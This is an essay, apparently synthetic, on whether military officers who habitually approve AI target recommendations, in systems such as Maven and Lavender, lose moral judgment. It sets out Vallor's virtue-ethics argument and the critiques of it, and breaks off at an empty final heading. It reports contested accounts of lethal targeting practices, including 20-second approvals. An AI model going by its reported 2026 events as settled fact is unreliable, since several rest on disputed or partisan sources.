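# Moral deskilling of military decision-makers who approve machine recommendations

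## What approving a machine's target recommendation involves

Moral deskilling occurs when people lose moral skill, never acquire it, or see it devalued because machines or procedures have taken over the practice that builds it. In the military, the term mainly concerns officers who use decision-support systems when deciding on lethal strikes. These systems find, sort or rank options, while a person keeps the formal decision. The central question is whether an officer who approves hundreds of machine-proposed targets can still judge one unaided. The philosopher Shannon Vallor has argued that handing moral practice to machines can erode this ability. Other writers doubt that individual officers lose anything, or think that good software could sharpen their judgment.

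An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) explain in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that if such a weapon mistakes a civilian for a fighter, it attacks the civilian unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. The person's approval is therefore the main safeguard, but Blanchard and Bruun warn that this person may come to passively approve whatever the system recommends. The word "support" can mislead. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, use the term without assuming that the software strengthens the human role, since in many instances it appears to diminish it.

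### From detection to approval

Armies describe targeting as a cycle. Blanchard and Bruun condense several published doctrines into four phases: commanders set goals, staffs identify targets and draw up lists, forces carry out the attack, and analysts assess the result. In practice the phases overlap and staffs often go back a step. The part that matters for the approving officer runs from the first detection of an object or person to her decision to approve or reject the target.

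The process now begins with software searching for possible targets, because drones and satellites collect far more imagery than people can watch. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its pictures, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington research institute. Computer-vision models, which recognise objects in images, put a yellow box around a possible target on the user's screen, and an analyst confirms or corrects the label.

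Someone must then identify the object or person. For a vehicle, this may mean checking a label against radar or intercepted signals, which the software gathers on one map. For a person, the inference is often looser. Blanchard and Bruun describe systems that mark an individual as a possible target because data on his daily movements and contacts resemble those of other suspects. This statistical resemblance does not settle the legal question of whether he belongs to an armed force. Anna Rosalie Greipl, in the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), points out that even an output with no formal bearing on a person's legal status is likely to affect how officers classify him.

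Nomination puts a candidate forward for attack, and ranking sets the order in which staff consider the candidates. Software can do both, and it can also rank the aircraft or missiles available for a strike by distance, fuel and time to target. Ranking determines which cases the officer sees early, which she sees late and which she never sees. An essay in War on the Rocks, an American outlet on defence and strategy, uses the phrase "triage trap" to describe how the workflow fixes the range of options before the commander looks at any of them. The officer can examine the case on her screen carefully, but she cannot weigh it against one that the software left out.

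Before a strike, staff estimate the civilian harm it would cause, and here too they use numbers from software. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* (2024) lists four digital tools that the Israeli army uses, including one that estimates how many civilians are in an area before an attack, and warns that such tools may be increasing the danger to civilians. Blanchard and Bruun cite other commentators who expect software that maps critical infrastructure to improve the estimates.

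In legal review, a lawyer assesses whether the attack would comply with international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war. The lawyer mainly applies two of its rules. Distinction requires attackers to direct force only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the expected military advantage. Software affects this step mainly indirectly, because the lawyer reasons from an identification and a civilian estimate that software helped to produce.

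In the last step, the officer can accept the recommendation, refuse it, or ask for more information or higher authority. According to the War on the Rocks essay, British doctrine has a legal adviser tell her whether the force could lawfully strike and a separate policy adviser tell her whether it should. In the essay's hypothetical case, a commander responsible for many deaths is sheltering near a site of great cultural importance. The strike would be lawful, but he is in secret contact with a faction exploring a ceasefire, and he is about to move. A ranking of weapons does not help the officer decide whether to strike. Even when software has done everything else, she still has three judgments to make: whether to believe the identification, whether the likely deaths are acceptable, and whether a lawful strike is wise. She may work through each of them from the underlying evidence or just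 press the button, and the record will show an approval either way.

### The Maven Smart System

The main American system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017. The software company Palantir integrates it. CSIS describes public Pentagon demonstrations in which a user selects a target that the software has detected, compares the available aircraft or weapons, orders the strike and watches its effects, all in one interface. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said in March 2026 that this work had previously required eight or nine separate systems.

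The best-known claim about Maven is that it greatly reduces the number of people needed for targeting. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, studied how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. She reports that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, shorten this to 20 people doing what had required 2,000. But this compares a war with exercises, in which teams worked up from simulations to live fire at practice targets, with no civilians to misidentify and no enemy shooting back. The comparison also measures output per person and doesn't show how well people in either cell judged.

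The smaller cell's effect on practice in judging is harder to determine. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, said in a March 2026 interview that people used to spend about 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. If that is roughly right, most of the labour that disappeared was drudgery, and people may have lost little moral practice with it. But many people, some of them presumably junior, shared the remaining 3 percent, and far fewer can do so in a cell of 20. Army leaders hope to go faster still. Probasco reports that they aim to make 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour, counting targets dismissed as well as targets chosen. If 20 people divided those decisions evenly, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time.

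Maven moved from exercises to a large campaign in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. According to NDTV's *War In The Time Of AI*, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, reported 1,000 targets struck on the opening day and more than 13,000 by April. CSIS attributes part of the first day's total to Maven and calls it ten times what was possible before the system existed. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads the command, wrote on 11 March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", and that AI tools had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds.

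Press reports qualify that assurance but don't contradict it. Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command personnel had relied too much on Maven to identify targets and plan the initial attack, according to NDTV's *'Human Pulled The Trigger, Machine Helped'*. The article also quotes David Petraeus, the retired general and former CIA director, who believes that a human made the decision even in a strike that hit a school. Both accounts can be true, since a person can make the final decision and still rely too heavily on the software. Former officials who spoke to O'Connor for *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) thought that the systems had largely worked as programmed and that the people behind them might be unable to keep up.

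Iran's envoy Gholamhossein Darzi told the UN Security Council on 24 November 2026 that the United States had used Maven, together with the language model Claude, to identify and prioritise targets and to supply strike coordinates. Tehran Times' *The Silicon Valley kill chain* (2026) carries his statement. Darzi spoke for a party to the war and relied on published reports, so his statement does not independently confirm the accusation.

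The War on the Rocks essay divides a day by 1,000 strikes to get about 86 seconds per targeting decision. This figure measures the tempo of the campaign, but it can't be used to work out how long any officer looked at a target. The calculation treats the decisions as a single queue that started on the first day, whereas commands have many officers working side by side and, according to Bloomberg, staff were selecting first-day targets before the war began.

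### Lavender

*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) draws on the accounts of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the Gaza war and worked with AI-generated targets. The army disputes the overall picture they gave. They said that Israel's Lavender system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that in the first weeks of the war the army let officers adopt its lists without examining the underlying raw intelligence. One source described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was male. The officers put the system's error rate at about 10 percent, a figure that nobody outside the army has audited. In another part of the testimony, reproduced in TRT World's *Israel's AI system 'Lavender' decides who lives and dies in Gaza*, an officer described handling dozens of targets a day and adding nothing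 "apart from being a stamp of approval".

Three dozen approvals at 20 seconds each take twelve minutes. Unless the officer had a great deal of other work, the length of his queue does not explain why he looked so briefly. He more likely had permission to look no further, or orders to keep up the supply of targets.

The Israeli army (IDF) rejects this picture. In a public explanation in June 2024, it said it was "completely false" that its tools select targets autonomously or that it uses them to strike in breach of international law. It said Lavender and a second tool, Habsora, help analysts cross-reference existing intelligence. The army went further in a response in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, saying that Lavender is simply a database, that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives, and that its directives oblige analysts to verify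 each target independently.

The officers and the army contradict each other about what Lavender is. Their accounts of human review partly address different questions, because the officers described what people did in the first weeks of the war and the army cited what its directives require. A directive is poor evidence of what a tired analyst does at night. Six anonymous witnesses cannot establish how common the 20-second check was across the army, but their account is good evidence that such checks happened, because it is specific and comes from people who did the work.

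Later writing has added more argument than new testimony on this point. In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) alleges that when staff approve thousands of targets in seconds, a human signature reveals almost nothing about who is being killed or why. His essay is openly partisan and appeared in +972 Magazine, which had also published the original investigation. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, a September 2026 interview with the German outlet netzpolitik.org, the researchers Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis that finds Lavender in violation of humanitarian law. That legal conclusion depends on disputed facts about how the army used the system.

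### The abilities at stake

If the 20-second checks happened as the officer described, they would be a clear case of habitual approval, which means repeatedly accepting machine recommendations with little or no independent judgment of each case. Whether the checks harmed the officer's judgment is a separate question, and answering it requires some terms from moral philosophy.

Practical wisdom, Aristotle's *phronesis*, is the settled ability to judge well what to do in a particular situation. An officer can recite the rule of proportionality and still lack this ability, because the rule does not specify how many deaths would be excessive in a given strike.

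Moral perception is noticing the features of a situation that bear on what is right, before any deliberation starts. An officer who sees small bicycles against a wall and thinks at once of children has perceived something morally important. A colleague looking at the same frame may notice only the wall, and then cannot weigh the possibility that children are nearby when deciding whether to approve the target.

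Moral skill is the practised know-how in noticing, weighing and acting on moral considerations. It is necessary for virtue but not sufficient, since a skilled officer may see what is wrong with a strike and still approve it to please her commander. Aristotle held that people form character and judgment through repeated action, a process called habituation, so the daily routine of a targeting cell could shape the people in it for better or worse. Moral upskilling is a gain in moral skill that a technology or a change in work brings about, as might happen if software prompted officers to look for signs of civilians that they used to miss.

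### Four explanations for one bad approval

Major Hallam, an invented officer, spent eight years judging targets from raw footage and intelligence files, and she was good at it. Her army then moves her to a cell where software gives her forty recommendations each shift. One evening it recommends striking a house as a militant's residence, with a high confidence score and an estimate that no civilians are present. The drone footage beside the recommendation shows children's clothes on a washing line. Hallam approves the strike. Her approval could have at least four different explanations, which people often conflate in public debate.

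She may have shown automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output over other evidence when making a decision. The clothes were on her screen, and without the recommendation she would have noticed them and asked questions. She still has the skill but did not use it. This can happen in her first week in the cell, and it is as likely to happen to a veteran as to a novice.

Skill decay is the decline of an acquired skill through lack of use. Suppose that for three years Hallam has seldom had to search footage herself. One night the software fails, and a colleague hands her the raw footage of the house. She studies it carefully but misses the clothes, which she would have caught three years earlier. Nothing on the screen swayed her this time, so she missed them because she has become worse at the task.

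Hallam's case would be one of failure to acquire the skill if she had instead joined the cell straight from officer training and never judged a target without a recommendation in front of her. When the software failed, she would miss the clothes, as she would have on any earlier day. She would not have lost any skill, because she had the aid from the start and never learned to judge targets without it. An army could fill a generation of posts this way without any officer's judgment getting worse.

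Or the army may have narrowed her role so that it no longer requires the skill. Her new instructions are to confirm that the house is not on a no-strike list and that the form is complete. She notices the clothes and is troubled by them, but she has neither the authority nor a procedure to raise the matter. If the officer quoted by Abraham had instructions to check only that a target was male, his 20-second check is an example of a narrowed role. Narrowing an officer's role does not immediately make her less capable, though she may lose the skill later through disuse.

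In all four versions, the log records that Major Hallam approved the house as a target. Better statistics on approvals would not distinguish the versions, because they would measure the officer and the software together. When the software is right, an officer with excellent judgment and one with very poor judgment both approve and both score well. When it is wrong, both may approve again, the first because she deferred to it and the second because she had no basis for questioning it.

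Testing how well an officer does the task without the machine helps distinguish automation bias, a narrowed role, decayed skill and skill that was never learned. An officer with automation bias recovers as soon as the recommendation disappears. So does an officer in a narrowed role, provided the tester also gives her the full file and the authority to refuse. An officer whose skill has decayed still does badly, as does one who never learned. To tell those two apart, the tester must compare the officer's unaided performance with her own from years before or with that of officers who trained without the software. The test should remove the label, confidence score and ranking but keep the footage and intelligence, because an officer who loses that data as well will do badly for reasons unrelated to skill.

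The public accounts of Maven and Lavender describe people working with the systems running, so they cannot show whether those people have lost moral skill or failed to acquire it, even if the speed of their reviews is alarming. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, attributes the hurried reviews that journalists reported to a likely mix of automation bias, pressure to produce many targets, and fatigue. An officer affected by all three could still judge well when rested, under less pressure, and without the software.

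An unaided test of moral judgment would be harder to score than a test of eyesight or arithmetic. A tester could easily score whether Hallam notices the clothes, but would find it much harder to score whether she is right to refuse the strike once she has noticed them, because experienced officers may disagree and there is no answer key. Scoring only the noticing would measure moral perception but miss a good part of practical wisdom.

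## The virtue-ethical case that habitual approval erodes moral judgment

The public accounts of Maven and Lavender include no test of anyone's judgment without the machine's help. The reason to expect moral judgment to erode comes from an argument about how people acquire it, and Shannon Vallor gave that argument its best-known military form. She wrote *The Future of Military Virtue* (Vallor, 2013) for a NATO conference on cyber conflict, and most of her examples are armed drones, robots and software that defends networks. The numbered premises below set out her argument.

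1. People acquire virtues such as courage, honesty and compassion through repeated practice. They are not born with them.
2. Virtue requires moral skill, although a person can have the skill and still lack the virtue.
3. Soldiers acquire moral skill in the use of force by repeatedly making decisions about the use of force.
4. Approving or vetoing a machine's decisions takes a much narrower set of skills than making those decisions.
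5. As automation advances, approving and vetoing replace deciding in more and more of a force's work, and no other practice makes up for the loss.
6. A force that mostly approves and vetoes therefore stops producing the moral skill that its members need for virtue.

Vallor's conclusion depends on soldiers having no other good place to cultivate moral skill once they stop doing so where they apply force or directly supervise it. She does not state this assumption outright, but she asks where else they would cultivate that skill and finds no good answer. If officers could keep up their practice elsewhere, they could approve targets all day without losing moral skill.

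### Aristotle on learning by doing

In his account of habituation in Book II of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that people have sight before they use it but acquire a virtue only by exercising it, much as they learn a craft. "We become just by doing just acts", he writes, in the translation that Ringquist and Thompson (2026) quote in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*. Practice can also make people worse. Aristotle observes in the same chapter that playing the lyre produces both good and bad players, which is why learners need teachers.

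Aristotle then asks how people can become just by doing just acts, since doing such acts seems to require being just already. He answers with an analogy to grammar. Someone who produces a correct sentence by chance, or at another person's suggestion, is not thereby a grammarian, because a grammarian gets it right from his own knowledge. Vallor quotes Aristotle's three conditions for virtue: the agent must know what she is doing, choose the act for its own sake, and act from a firm and unchangeable character.

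Suppose Major Hallam, the invented officer who receives forty recommendations a shift, glances at the software's recommendation to strike an ammunition store and approves it. Nobody is near the store, and the strike is justified. But her approval does not rest on her own knowledge of the target, and a hundred such approvals would not teach her to tell an ammunition store from a family home.

Vallor accepts that learners begin by following someone else's lead. A child learning honesty needs an honest person to imitate, and only later sees for herself whom to tell the truth to, when, and how much of it. But Vallor thinks software cannot guide an officer in the same way, because a machine's speed and way of processing information are too unlike a person's for it to serve as a model of virtue. This was a reasonable view of the targeting software of 2013, and it still holds for a program that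 draws a yellow box around a truck. It is less clearly true of a language model that writes out considerations for and against a strike, since an officer could at least study and criticise them.

Practical wisdom takes especially long to acquire. Aristotle says that it concerns particulars, which are learned through experience, and he remarks that there are young geometers but no young people with practical wisdom. Ringquist and Thompson apply this to command, where doctrine supplies rules but a commander must also be sensitive to morally important details that nobody could have listed in advance.

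### What Braverman saw in the machine shop

Vallor took the word "deskilling" from the sociology of work, where the American Marxist Harry Braverman gave the idea its classic form in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). Among his main examples were skilled machinists, who used to read the drawing, plan the sequence of cuts and guide the tool. With automated machine tools, someone in an office planned the cuts and wrote the program, and the machinist loaded the metal and watched. Güneysu, in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints* (2026), summarises the process as a growing separation between planning a job and carrying it out, which gives managers more control and lets them divide skilled labour into cheaper parts.

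Targeting software divides the work in a similar way. The software and the people who configure it determine where to look, what counts as suspicious and which case comes first, and the officer deals with the result. But Braverman's machinist lost wages and bargaining power along with his craft, so he had good reason to notice and complain. Hallam keeps her rank, pay and formal authority to refuse, so she could lose a good deal of skill before she or the army noticed.

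Vallor concedes that scholars lost interest in deskilling because computers seemed to improve as many jobs as they degraded. Clerks, for example, moved from filing and copying to more demanding work. She returned to the subject in a 2015 article that considered moral upskilling alongside deskilling. Green, in *Artificial Intelligence Decision Making and Moral Deskilling*, credits that article with developing the idea of moral deskilling. In a later essay, *AI and the Automation of Wisdom*, Vallor warns that although automation has tended to open new fields for human expertise, present technical, political and economic conditions may well break that pattern.

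### From armed robots to ranked targets

Vallor bases her claim that approval is the narrower task on weapons that act by themselves unless someone stops them. The operator may have a fraction of a second to veto an action and dozens or hundreds of machines to supervise at once. She suggests that such an operator could have less discretion than an air traffic controller.

These reasons do not automatically apply to decision support. If Hallam works an eight-hour shift, forty recommendations leave her twelve minutes for each, which is enough to study the footage and ask for more. If her work still uses fewer skills than it once did, that is because the software now does tasks she used to do herself, such as searching the imagery, picking out the house and estimating who is inside, and not because she is rushed.

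One of Vallor's examples is a 2012 algorithm by researchers at West Point, the US Army's academy, for ranking the most valuable targets in a terrorist network. It tended to rank mid-level lieutenants above senior commanders, and the researchers suggested that it might assess targets better than people do on their own. Soldiers could act on its ranking with a drone strike, a Special Forces assault or an attempt at capture. Vallor counts any of these operations as automated warfare, even if humans control every weapon, because a computer has chosen the target.

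She then imagines officers relying on similar algorithms to decide whether it would be more ethical to kill or capture him, and when and with what weapon to attack. What moral skills would these officers still have a chance to use? She fears that they might serve only as technical specialists who pass the algorithm's decisions intact down the chain of command.

The West Point algorithm did much less than this. It identified the people whose removal would do the most damage to a network. An officer can leave that task to software and still decide for herself whether the deaths of bystanders would be acceptable. Yet the ranking has moral consequences, because it shifts the attack from a leader to a subordinate who may bear less responsibility for the group's violence. An officer who receives the list ready-made can easily overlook the question of whether that matters, which she would have to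 consider if she drew up the list herself. Vallor also imagines commanders giving the algorithm the authority to choose, whereas in decision support an officer keeps that authority. Her example therefore describes Hallam's cell only to the extent that Hallam has stopped exercising that authority.

### Who is fit to overrule the machine

Vallor's supervisor argument casts doubt on a promise governments often make in answer to fears about automated warfare, that a person who can refuse will stay in charge. She discusses software that defends government networks and asks a human supervisor for permission to strike back at an intruder. She argues that to deserve the authority to override the software, the supervisor must have become expert in making decisions "of the very same or a similar kind". As she reads most theories of expertise, people become expert only by making such decisions repeatedly,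 learning from their successes and mistakes, and being corrected by experts. Once software makes the decisions, supervisors can no longer learn this way, and the expertise that human oversight depends on declines.

In a targeting cell, this would happen over the length of careers. Hallam arrives with eight years of practice on raw files. Suppose that in her first year she refuses two of the forty recommendations in a typical shift, and that her refusals are sound. The army concludes from the results that human oversight works. It is right about that year, but Hallam's good refusals come from experience that the army has just stopped giving its officers.

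Lieutenant Marsh, also invented, joins the cell straight from officer training. She learns a good deal sitting beside Hallam, including how the software tends to go wrong and why a washing line deserves a second look. But she has not done the work that made Hallam good at refusing, and the cell gives her little feedback. Analysts assess the damage after an approved strike and may discover a mistake, but when Marsh refuses a strike, nobody attacks the house and she seldom finds out who was living there.

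Fifteen years later Hallam has retired and Marsh runs the cell. She can teach her lieutenants the warning signs Hallam taught her, but when a case comes up that Hallam never mentioned, no one in the room has the experience to see that something is wrong. Charles Ess, who writes about autonomous systems in general, calls this kind of failure to acquire a skill "no-skilling".

The cell can lose its expertise without any officer becoming less skilled. Suppose it starts with 20 officers of Hallam's background, a tenth of the remaining veterans leave each year, and newcomers like Marsh replace them. The share of veterans after *t* years is 0.9 to the power *t*, which is about 48 percent after seven years, 35 percent after ten and 12 percent after twenty, when two or three veterans are left. The turnover rate is made up, but any steady rate produces a similar decline, faster or slower. A trial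 of the software in its early years would overstate how well the cell could oversee it later, because most of the officers in it would have learned their judgment under the old system.

People can sometimes judge work that they could not do themselves. A referee need not have played at the level he referees, and a mathematician can check a proof that she would never have found. Checking a proof is easier than finding one because every step is written down. A targeting recommendation is harder to check because the mistake may be something the software left out. Nothing in the recommendation points to the washing line, so to find it Hallam has to look at the footage much as she would without one.

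Vallor's phrase "or a similar kind" also makes it uncertain how much moral skill is lost. Marsh may have commanded a checkpoint or served in a unit without such software, and some of that experience may carry over to targeting. Exercises might help too, though Vallor doubts that simulations have enough moral gravity to form real virtue.

Some ways of approving targets would also count as practice. If the cell's rules made Hallam study the footage and record a verdict before she saw the software's recommendation, she would make forty judgments a shift, possibly more than she ever made from raw files. She could also compare each one with the recommendation. Vallor's argument applies to habitual approval, so it gives no reason to expect her to lose skill under such rules.

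### Snap judgments in combat

A soldier might reply that war never offered much time for moral reflection. People under fire decide in seconds, and commanders seldom review those decisions under good conditions. On this view, software had little deliberation to displace.

Vallor answers this objection by saying that fast decisions depend on moral knowledge too. She argues that it takes a remarkable amount of this knowledge to keep an operation that involves lethal force from falling into moral chaos. Some commanders lack this knowledge. If everyone in the chain of command lacked it, moral catastrophe would become much more likely, even with good rules of engagement, because nobody would know how to apply them well. She adds that a virtuous person can see the right course quickly, without laborious calculation or formal principles. A quick decision may draw on years of practice, as an experienced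 doctor's first impression of a patient does.

If she is right, the length of a review is a poor measure of its quality. Twenty seconds might be enough for an officer who had judged such cases for years and knew what to look for. The more damaging detail in the testimony about Lavender is that the check served mainly to confirm that the target was male.

Vallor's answer runs into a difficulty, because by her own account practice builds expertise only when people can learn from their mistakes and more expert colleagues correct them. A patrol leader who fires on a car at night may never discover who was in it. If much combat experience was like this, soldiers learned poorly from it, and taking it away would do less harm than Vallor fears. Analysts at headquarters probably learned more from target analysis, since senior colleagues could question their reading of a file. But they may have done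 little of it even before the software arrived, if Drew Cukor is right that people spent only 3 percent of their time on analysis.

### The value of moral skill if machines judge better

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist, expects that machines could one day make fewer moral errors in battle than the best-trained soldiers. Vallor grants this for the sake of argument but maintains that the loss of human moral skill would still matter. She compares it with the decline of handicraft. Even if machines could make every beautiful and useful object people wanted, she thinks it would be sad if humans could no longer make such things. People value the maker's skill as well as the product. She thinks moral skill has this intrinsic value to a far greater degree.

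The comparison is hard to sustain where lives are at stake, because an apprentice potter's mistakes waste clay, while an apprentice's targeting mistakes kill people who gain nothing from her moral development. Vallor accepts that a fall in civilian deaths must count in any moral assessment of autonomous weapons, and claims only that it "cannot be the whole story". She doesn't say how to weigh fewer deaths against the loss of skill. The intrinsic value of moral skill could be a good reason for an army to accept slower or more expensive targeting, but it is a poor reason to accept more civilian deaths.

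Vallor's second defence of moral skill appeals to the effects of military virtue. She argues that soldiers who hold themselves to professional ideals show more restraint towards civilians, and may show some towards enemies they recognise as fellow professionals. The ideals also help soldiers live with brutal acts and help civilians welcome them home. She contrasts American veterans of the Second World War, who came back to parades, with veterans of Vietnam, who met indifference and often hostility. Drawing on Augustine, she adds that soldiers need compassion in war so that common morality survives until peace returns.

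These benefits could matter even to someone who does not value moral skill for its own sake, but they need evidence, and the Vietnam example is weak. Americans had many reasons for receiving those veterans coldly, including opposition to the war itself, so the contrast does not isolate the effect of military virtue.

A simpler, practical reason to keep the skill is that somebody has to be able to tell whether the software judges better than people do. Green warns that if people hand over many complex capabilities to AI, very few may be able to notice when the systems make mistakes. An army in that position could go on believing that its software made better moral judgments than its officers long after this had stopped being true.

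### Deference as a habit

Vallor worries that officers will stop practicing moral judgment. Ringquist and Thompson, who teach at the US Army's Command and General Staff School, argue that officers who leave deliberation to a tool are still forming a habit, and that repeated deference shapes character as much as repeated independent judgment does. On this view, each quick approval trains Hallam to accept the next recommendation.

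Suppose Hallam approves the software's targets from Monday to Thursday and judges raw files unaided on Friday. If approving targets harms her skill only by taking time away from practice, Fridays might be enough to preserve it. If it also builds a habit of acceptance, she may carry that habit into Friday and accept the first plausible reading of a file that no software has processed.

Ringquist and Thompson do not test whether habitual approval erodes moral judgment. They use the war in Gaza to show how far AI has accelerated targeting, but expressly decline to say whether the leaders involved lost any moral skill. They do not oppose the technology. They think an officer who routinely ignores tools that could improve her decisions may lack prudence, and they see more danger in accepting recommendations without reflection than in the assistance itself.

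They also use *akrasia*, Aristotle's term for weakness of will, to describe the temptation to take the machine's quick and technically correct answer. The term fits an officer who presses the button knowing that she should study the footage, but not one who has come to believe that the footage needs no study. Aristotle thought weakness of will was curable because the weak-willed person regrets what he has done. An officer whose standards have slipped feels no such regret, so she is less likely to correct herself.

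Güneysu, a legal scholar who writes mainly about autonomous weapons, proposes a social explanation of deference based on Herbert Kelman's 1973 account of how authorisation, routine and dehumanisation weaken restraints against mass violence. Güneysu argues that after a run of successful operations, soldiers come to treat the machine as an authority and no longer feel personally responsible for following it. Routine leaves them fewer occasions to ask moral questions, and reducing victims to numbers makes those questions seem less pressing. He also takes from Schwarz's *Silicon Valley Goes to War* the idea that working with these systems forces people to reason about morality in terms of speed and optimisation.

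In *Conscientious Centaurs*, Alexander (2025), a US Navy officer, discusses the defence analyst Paul Scharre's warning that people who use algorithms as a "moral crutch" become weaker moral agents. Alexander objects that Scharre assumes operators will feel no moral burden for what autonomous weapons do. He thinks operators may become so closely bound up with a machine that its actions injure their own consciences. Both men could be right, because an officer might feel guilty about a strike and still lack the skill to recognise what she should have noticed in the file.

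Güneysu goes further than Vallor or Ringquist and Thompson by claiming that early signs of moral deskilling have appeared in Gaza. He relies on reports that Israeli soldiers ridiculed the dead, filmed the demolition of buildings and approved Lavender's targets in seconds. These reports are weak evidence of lost skill, though they may show serious wrongdoing. The soldiers who filmed demolitions were not necessarily the people who approved targets, and Güneysu has no measure of how either group judged before the army began using the software. Ridicule of the dead suggests contempt, which someone with sharp moral perception can also feel. Güneysu himself names other causes, including the army's rules of engagement and the distance that its superior technology creates, and he calls for research into how much of the dehumanisation AI has caused.

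Güneysu also replies to two sets of critics. Nigel Biggar holds that AI will leave soldiers "differently skilled", and Güneysu answers that a soldier with lesser skills is also differently skilled. That is true, but it does not show that soldiers' new skills will be lesser ones. Guha and Galliott call Vallor's expectation speculative. Güneysu answers that researchers have documented deskilling in other occupations, such as nursing, and that one should expect the same of armies. This assumes that moral judgment declines in the way occupational skills do, which critics of Vallor have no reason to grant without evidence.

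### Which premises need evidence

Vallor says that whether a given technology deskills people is "an empirical question" and that the answer depends on the context in which they use it. But some of her premises concern the meaning of words, such as the claim that virtue requires moral skill but is not the same as moral skill. No experiment could refute that claim, because it is part of the Aristotelian concept of virtue.

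Vallor defines virtues as habituated states of character, which makes it true by definition that virtue comes from practice. But an army mainly wants to know whether officers who approve targets will judge worse. A definition cannot establish that, so Vallor also needs the psychological claim that people do not learn to judge well without practice.

The *TWCF Project Description*, a plan for research at the Australian National University, similarly separates the philosophical and empirical parts of the deskilling argument. The researchers propose to test the theory by philosophical analysis and the empirical claims by experiments in social psychology. They say the technologies are too powerful and too new to wait for a longitudinal study, which would follow people's moral skill over time.

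Whether approval uses fewer skills than deciding depends on how people work, and the answer may differ between two cells with identical software. An observer could investigate it by recording what the officers look at, what they ask and why they refuse recommendations. Researchers would have to count both approvals and decisions across a force to find out whether approvals are replacing decisions, and follow officers through the rest of their careers to find out whether other practice makes up for the loss.

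Vallor offers little defence of the premise that soldiers learn moral skill in the use of force by making decisions about force. In peacetime most officers never order a killing, yet some of them judge well when war comes. They must have learned this elsewhere, perhaps in exercises, in disciplining and caring for their own soldiers, or in civilian life. If moral skill transfers in this way, an officer who approves targets all day still has plenty of other chances to practise it. Vallor does observe that courage and compassion require very different things in battle and in civic life. This is some reason to think soldiers need military experience, but it does not show that they must learn these virtues from scratch in war.

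Officers will have fewer chances to practise moral judgment elsewhere if machines are taking over moral decisions there too. Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman are concerned about practical wisdom in general. According to Yang's *Against Moral Deference*, their concern would remain even if AI became technically perfect. If Eisikovits and Feldman are right, Marsh might arrive at officer training with less practice in judgment than Hallam had at the same age. Yang disagrees, arguing that artificial moral agents could help people cultivate practical wisdom under the right accountability structure.

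Vallor also leaves open how much practice an officer needs. If Hallam judged one target in ten without the software, that might preserve her skill or only slow its decline, and the six premises don't establish which. Aristotle says that practical wisdom, unlike other kinds of knowledge, cannot be forgotten. If so, Hallam may keep hers without practice, but this wouldn't help Marsh, who never acquired it.

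## The case that institutions, not individual skills, are what changes

Vallor argues that individual officers lose moral skill without practice or never acquire it. In *Tools of war and virtue*, Hovd (2023) agrees that armies could lose moral skill through automation but thinks Vallor is wrong to locate that loss in individuals. Hovd argues that officers can keep the same character and abilities while technology changes the organisation around them, until those abilities are no longer enough.

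### Whether military virtue is a separate kind of virtue

Vallor writes, in a 2015 article that Hovd quotes, that soldiers can acquire military virtues only in war, not in a classroom or a simulator. Hovd thinks this commits Vallor to treating military courage as a distinct virtue that has nothing in common with courage elsewhere. If military courage is instead a form of ordinary courage, a decent person who joins a targeting cell already knows a great deal about right and wrong. She has to learn some practical skills and how to read an unfamiliar situation, but she does not need to build a new character.

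Hovd also points out that most modern soldiers see too little combat to form habits from it, so any virtue they show in war must build on what they brought with them. If only people with experience of war could judge it, civilians would have no standing to oversee an army. He asks how the US Congress would then be better placed than the inexperienced supervisor in Vallor's example, who has no wisdom to offer the machines.

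Hovd's main case, which Vallor also uses, is Hugh Thompson's intervention in the My Lai massacre. On 16 March 1968, American soldiers murdered between 347 and 504 unarmed people in the Vietnamese village of Son My. Thompson, a warrant officer, landed his observation helicopter between fleeing villagers and advancing American troops. Vallor treats this as a model of military virtue. Hovd looks at Thompson's life before the army: a family that valued discipline and denounced racism in Georgia, the Boy Scouts, and the Episcopal church. He suggests that a man with this background might supervise autonomous weapons well without having learned his morals in combat.

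Thompson's upbringing may explain what he did, but one biography can't establish that. Some of the soldiers who did the killing had presumably been scouts and churchgoers too. My Lai was also a test of courage more than of discernment, because once Thompson realised that soldiers were massacring villagers, he did not have to work out whether it was wrong. Major Hallam needed discernment to notice the children's clothes on the washing line.

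Vallor also does not need the strong claim that Hovd attacks, that only war can teach military virtue. A kind person may be bad at telling a family that a patient has died until she has done it several times, even though kindness in a hospital is the same virtue as kindness at home. If judging targets is similar, Hallam's decency gives her a start, but she also needs practice. Hovd grants that newcomers must learn to read the situation, and years of habitual approval might erode this ability. His criticism works against the strong claim, but it is much weaker against the view that officers need practice to apply ordinary virtue to targets.

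### Skill that depends on the organisation

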